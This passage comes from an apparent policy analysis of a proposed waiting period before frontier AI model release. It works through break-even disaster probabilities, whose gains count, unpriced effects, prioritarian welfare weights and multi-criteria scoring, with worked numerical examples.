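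A range of η can make an assessment look more robust than it is, because every row rests on the same guesses about gains and losses. At η = 1.4 the waiting period's weighted gains are nearly eight times its weighted losses. Correcting the growth rates in California's cybercrime forecast cut the final year's benefit by about nine-tenths, and an error of that size in the waiting period's gains would leave them smaller than its losses. The UK government expects its analysts to calculate a switching value, meaning how far an assumption would have to move before an option stopped being worthwhile, for the option they recommend.

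### How likely a disaster would have to be

The table still leaves out catastrophes, because nobody has a good figure for how much the waiting period would reduce their likelihood. Break-even analysis can instead calculate how large the reduction would have to be for the waiting period to justify its cost. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022), a post by the law professor Daniel Farber, gives an example adapted from Cass Sunstein. A project has benefits of $60 million and costs of $55 million, but it kills a thousand sea otters. Anyone who values an otter at more than $5,000 should reject the project.

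For a disaster, the calculation is

needed cut in yearly probability = yearly shortfall / loss if the disaster happens

Suppose an AI-assisted attack on hospitals and power grids would kill 10,000 people and do $70 billion of damage. At $13 million a life, the total loss is $200 billion. The shortfall is $2 billion, so the waiting period breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of such an attack by one percentage point. If outside testers would prevent a quarter of these attacks, the yearly chance without the rule has to be at least 4% for the waiting period to break even.

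| Disaster | Loss | Needed cut in its yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 deaths and $70 billion of damage | $200 billion | 1 in 100 |
| 1 million deaths | $13 trillion | 1 in 6,500 |
| Everyone in the United States dies | $4,400 trillion | 1 in 2.2 million |

A rule that achieves half the needed cut in one row and half in another also breaks even. The needed cuts grow if the delay leads to deaths. If the delayed model would have prevented 380 deaths, the shortfall grows to about $7 billion, and the rule would have to cut the chance of the hospital attack by 3.5 percentage points to break even.

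I trust the first row more than the last. Security specialists have some basis for judging whether the yearly chance of a major attack is nearer 0.4% or 4%, but no one has experience telling a one-in-two-million change in extinction risk from a one-in-twenty-million change.

How an official words the question can also change the answer. A shortfall of $2 billion a year is about $6 per American, and people may accept "$6 each to make a major attack less likely" while rejecting "$2 billion for a one-point cut". Legal Planet suggests learning from economists who survey people's willingness to pay, since they have learned which wordings produce more meaningful answers.

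Sunstein would let break-even analysis settle nearly all cases that agencies can't fully quantify. Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, doubts that agencies, which turn to the method when they can't estimate a risk, can reliably say whether that risk is above or below a threshold. Regulators failed to foresee hijackers using passenger jets as weapons, or a tsunami causing a nuclear meltdown. Officials who have approved many similar projects without trouble also tend to treat a small risk as zero.

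Farber's most useful warning is about rare, very large losses. Suppose the waiting period cuts the yearly chance of an attack by half a percentage point, and an attack has a 95% chance of doing $100 billion of damage and a 5% chance of spreading and doing $10 trillion. If the damage would be $100 billion, the rule prevents $0.5 billion of expected damage a year, well below the $2 billion threshold. Averaged over both cases, it prevents about $3 billion a year, which exceeds the threshold. An official who asked only whether the benefit would probably exceed the threshold would wrongly reject the rule.

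A break-even figure can also become an excuse for not collecting evidence. Revesz (2014), in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, supports the method unless it diverts effort from measuring benefits. The AI incident reports that California now requires might eventually replace some of the guesses, at least for smaller harms.

### Whose effects count

Analysts rarely show how their results change with standing, meaning whose gains and losses count, perhaps because the law often fixes it. Standing can make a large difference to a state's assessment. The rows below assume that a state has a tenth of the country's users, workers and exposed people.

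| Whose gains and losses count | Unweighted total |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the original table | −$2.0 billion |
| Residents of a state with half of the developers' owners and staff | −$2.6 billion |
| Residents of a state with none of them | +$0.4 billion |

A state without frontier developers finds the waiting period worthwhile because the people who lose most live elsewhere. A British assessment would tend toward the same result, because the UK government defines social value as value to UK residents, and most owners of the leading developers live abroad.

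The choice of whose lives to count matters even more for the largest risks. The waiting period needs to cut the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in 2.2 million if only American lives count, but by only 1 in 53 million if all 8.2 billion people count and each life is valued the same as an American one. Estimates for people abroad, whether potential victims or users, will be rougher than domestic ones, so it is better to show them in a separate row than to include them in the main total.

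### Effects without a price

Sunstein (2014) points out in *The Limits of Quantification* that US agencies may consider factors such as human dignity and fairness even when they can't quantify them. Most assessments mention such effects, but in loose paragraphs. A list is more useful if it names the people affected and indicates roughly how large an effect would have to be to matter.

| Unpriced effect of the waiting period | Who bears or receives it | What would matter |
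|---|---|---|
| Lower chance of a severe attack | Everyone, including people abroad | A one-point cut in the yearly chance of a $200 billion attack covers the shortfall |
| Later arrival of medical tools | Patients, especially the old and the ill | Every 100 extra deaths add $1.3 billion to the shortfall |
| Less impersonation by voice cloning, beyond the money lost | People whose voices criminals copy, and their families | No good estimate |
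| Test results that inform later rules | Future regulators and the public | Depends on laws that nobody has written |
| Foreign developers gain ground | Owners and staff of US developers, and possibly national security | Depends on whether rivals are within 90 days |

Lists can be padded, and a long column of small benefits can look weightier than one serious cost. Lists also become outdated, as California's entry on reduced discrimination did. If each entry named the provision it depends on, deleting that provision would mean revising the entry.

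### Alternatives to a money total

All of these tools still start from what people would pay, whereas a social welfare function starts from how well each person's life goes. The analyst estimates everyone's well-being under each policy and combines the numbers with a stated formula. Utilitarians add the numbers up, while prioritarians first transform them so that a gain counts for more the worse off the recipient is. *Prioritarianism in Practice* (Adler and Norheim, 2022) explains the difference with a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, to which Derek Parfit added numbers.

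In Nagel's example, a family has one healthy child and one with a serious health condition. Their well-being would be 20 and 10 in the city, where treatment is available, and 25 and 9 in the suburb. A utilitarian would move to the suburb because the sum is higher there, 34 against 30. A prioritarian may choose the city, depending on how much priority the worse-off child gets. In the formula that Ferranna and colleagues use, a number γ sets that priority, and γ = 0 is utilitarian. The city ranks higher only when γ is above about 1.9. Prioritarians can therefore disagree about this case, and an assessment that used the method would have to show results for more than one γ.

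The extra priority makes little difference to the waiting period. If life expectancy is the same in every group, η is 1.4 and subsistence income is $1 a day, setting γ to 1 raises the weighted total from $16.1 billion to $17.0 billion, and setting it to 2 raises it to $17.9 billion. The effect is small because the formula measures well-being relative to a life at bare subsistence, which makes someone on $400,000 only 13% better off than someone on $30,000. Most of the weighting comes from the correction for the value of a dollar.

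Giving priority to the worse off matters far more when people die early. Ferranna and colleagues calculate weights for a typical high-income country, with γ = 1. If they judge people by their prospects, a dollar to a middle-aged person in the poorest fifth gets a weight of 3.7, compared with 3.3 under the utilitarian weights. If they judge people by how their lives turn out, someone in that fifth who dies in childhood gets a weight of about 20, and someone who dies in old age gets 1.8. The choice between prospects and outcomes would hardly affect the assessment of a rule on prices, but it could decide the result for a rule that prevents children's deaths. *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy* describes a related measure, the social value of risk reduction, which replaces the value of a statistical life.

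Multi-criteria scoring gives up the common unit. Officials choose criteria such as cost, safety and fairness, score each option on each one, and take a weighted average. Fairness then counts in the result without anyone having to price it, and everyone can see the weights. But the scoring can give unreliable results. In the invented example below, the best option on each criterion scores 100, the worst scores 0, and cost and protection count equally.

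| Option | Cost | Protection | Score without the one-year option | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | $0 | $0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 days | $3 billion | $4 billion | 60 | 66 |
| 90 days | $10 billion | $8 billion | 50 | 78 |
| One year | $40 billion | $10 billion | | 50 |

Adding a one-year wait, which nobody wants, changes the top-ranked option from a 30-day wait to a 90-day wait, because the 90-day wait's $10 billion cost looks small next to the one-year wait's $40 billion. Measured in money, the 30-day wait is best with or without the one-year option. Officials can prevent this change in ranking by fixing the scoring scales before they draw up the options, though someone still has to choose the scales.

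A legislature can also exclude some protections from the cost-benefit calculation. It might decide that everyone refused a loan by software has a right to a human review, and ask analysts only for the cheapest way to provide it. This suits cases where the calculation would trade one person's fair treatment for other people's convenience. The EU's AI rules are the usual model, but Mei and Sag (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* that these rules use the language of fundamental rights but in practice manage risk and balance interests. The delay to the AI Act's high-risk duties, which the European Commission proposed as part of a package to cut administrative costs, fits that description.

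The objection is a good reason not to treat European rules as proof that rights can replace cost-benefit analysis, but a weaker reason to reject rights themselves. A right to human review can be firm even though someone must decide how quickly the reviewer has to answer, and can fairly consider cost in doing so. Rights are less help with the waiting period, because people can invoke the right to life both for and against it.

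### Manipulation, missing data, mandate and delay

More numbers do give an analyst more to adjust. Suppose the 100 million exposed people are two equal groups, one on $10,000 and one on $50,000, with equal gains. Their average income is still $30,000, but the weighted total for the waiting period rises from $16 billion to $37 billion. In Hahn and Muller's study of an air pollution standard, the level of detail could change the sign of the net benefits when they used weights and valued lives by income. They also found that weighting only the benefits gave a higher total than weighting both benefits and costs.

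Common rules would remove much of this freedom. With weights held between 0.2 and 5, splitting the group raises the total only from about $15 billion to $18 billion. Ferranna and colleagues note that weights don't depend on the policy, so a government could publish one table for all its agencies before any of them knew what result the weights would produce. A single total can also be wrong or biased, as California's $282 billion benefit estimate was.

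Income data for AI users will often be missing. Equitable Growth describes a way around a similar problem. A survey of Head Start teachers recorded no household income above $60,000, so the analysis instead used the incomes of preschool teachers from a large census survey, matched to the Head Start teachers on marital status, education, race, age and receipt of government assistance. A small survey of who uses AI could support the same kind of matching.

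An agency can often calculate a break-even income instead of collecting data on users' actual incomes. At η = 1.4, the waiting period would fail the cost-benefit test only if the users in the original table had an average income below about $20,000. The agency can say that business and professional users earn more than that without subscriber records.

Whether agencies have the authority depends on how they use the results. Reporting a break-even η beside the ordinary total seems to fit easily within Executive Order 12866, which mentions distributive impacts and equity. Choosing a rule because its weighted total is positive is harder to justify now that the government has withdrawn the guidance that allowed it, but a statute can supply the authority. Legal Planet mentions a rule for which the Environmental Protection Agency couldn't quantify some risks and relied partly on Congress's policy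 of protecting the most vulnerable.

Legal Planet also warns that extra analysis takes staff time and delays rules that may be worth having. The cost of a delay depends on the disputed weights. If the waiting period loses $2 billion a year, three more months of study save $500 million. If it gains $16 billion a year, the same three months cost $4 billion in weighted terms. The UK government tells analysts to match their effort to the scale of the effects, and a rule on the format of incident reports does not need this kind of analysis.

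### What a state agency could afford

Most of these tools need no new data. Once an agency has a rough table of effects by group, it can calculate the totals at several values of η, the break-even η and the break-even income in a spreadsheet. Calculating a break-even probability requires only the shortfall and a described disaster. Listing the unpriced effects takes some thought but little money, and a state can estimate standing from the locations of companies, workers and users.

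The rough table takes the most work, because someone has to judge who ends up paying. California's privacy regulator wrote "Unknown passed on" where the state's form asked about costs to individuals. It could instead have shown two cases, one in which businesses absorb the whole $4.8 billion over ten years and one in which they pass all of it on, at about $12 a year for each Californian.

Matching survey records to build a stand-in population takes an economist comfortable with statistical software, though Equitable Growth thinks some state and local agencies may be able to do it. Most of these agencies probably can't construct full social welfare functions or run new surveys of what people would pay. A state could borrow published weights for a social welfare function and use break-even figures instead of a new survey.
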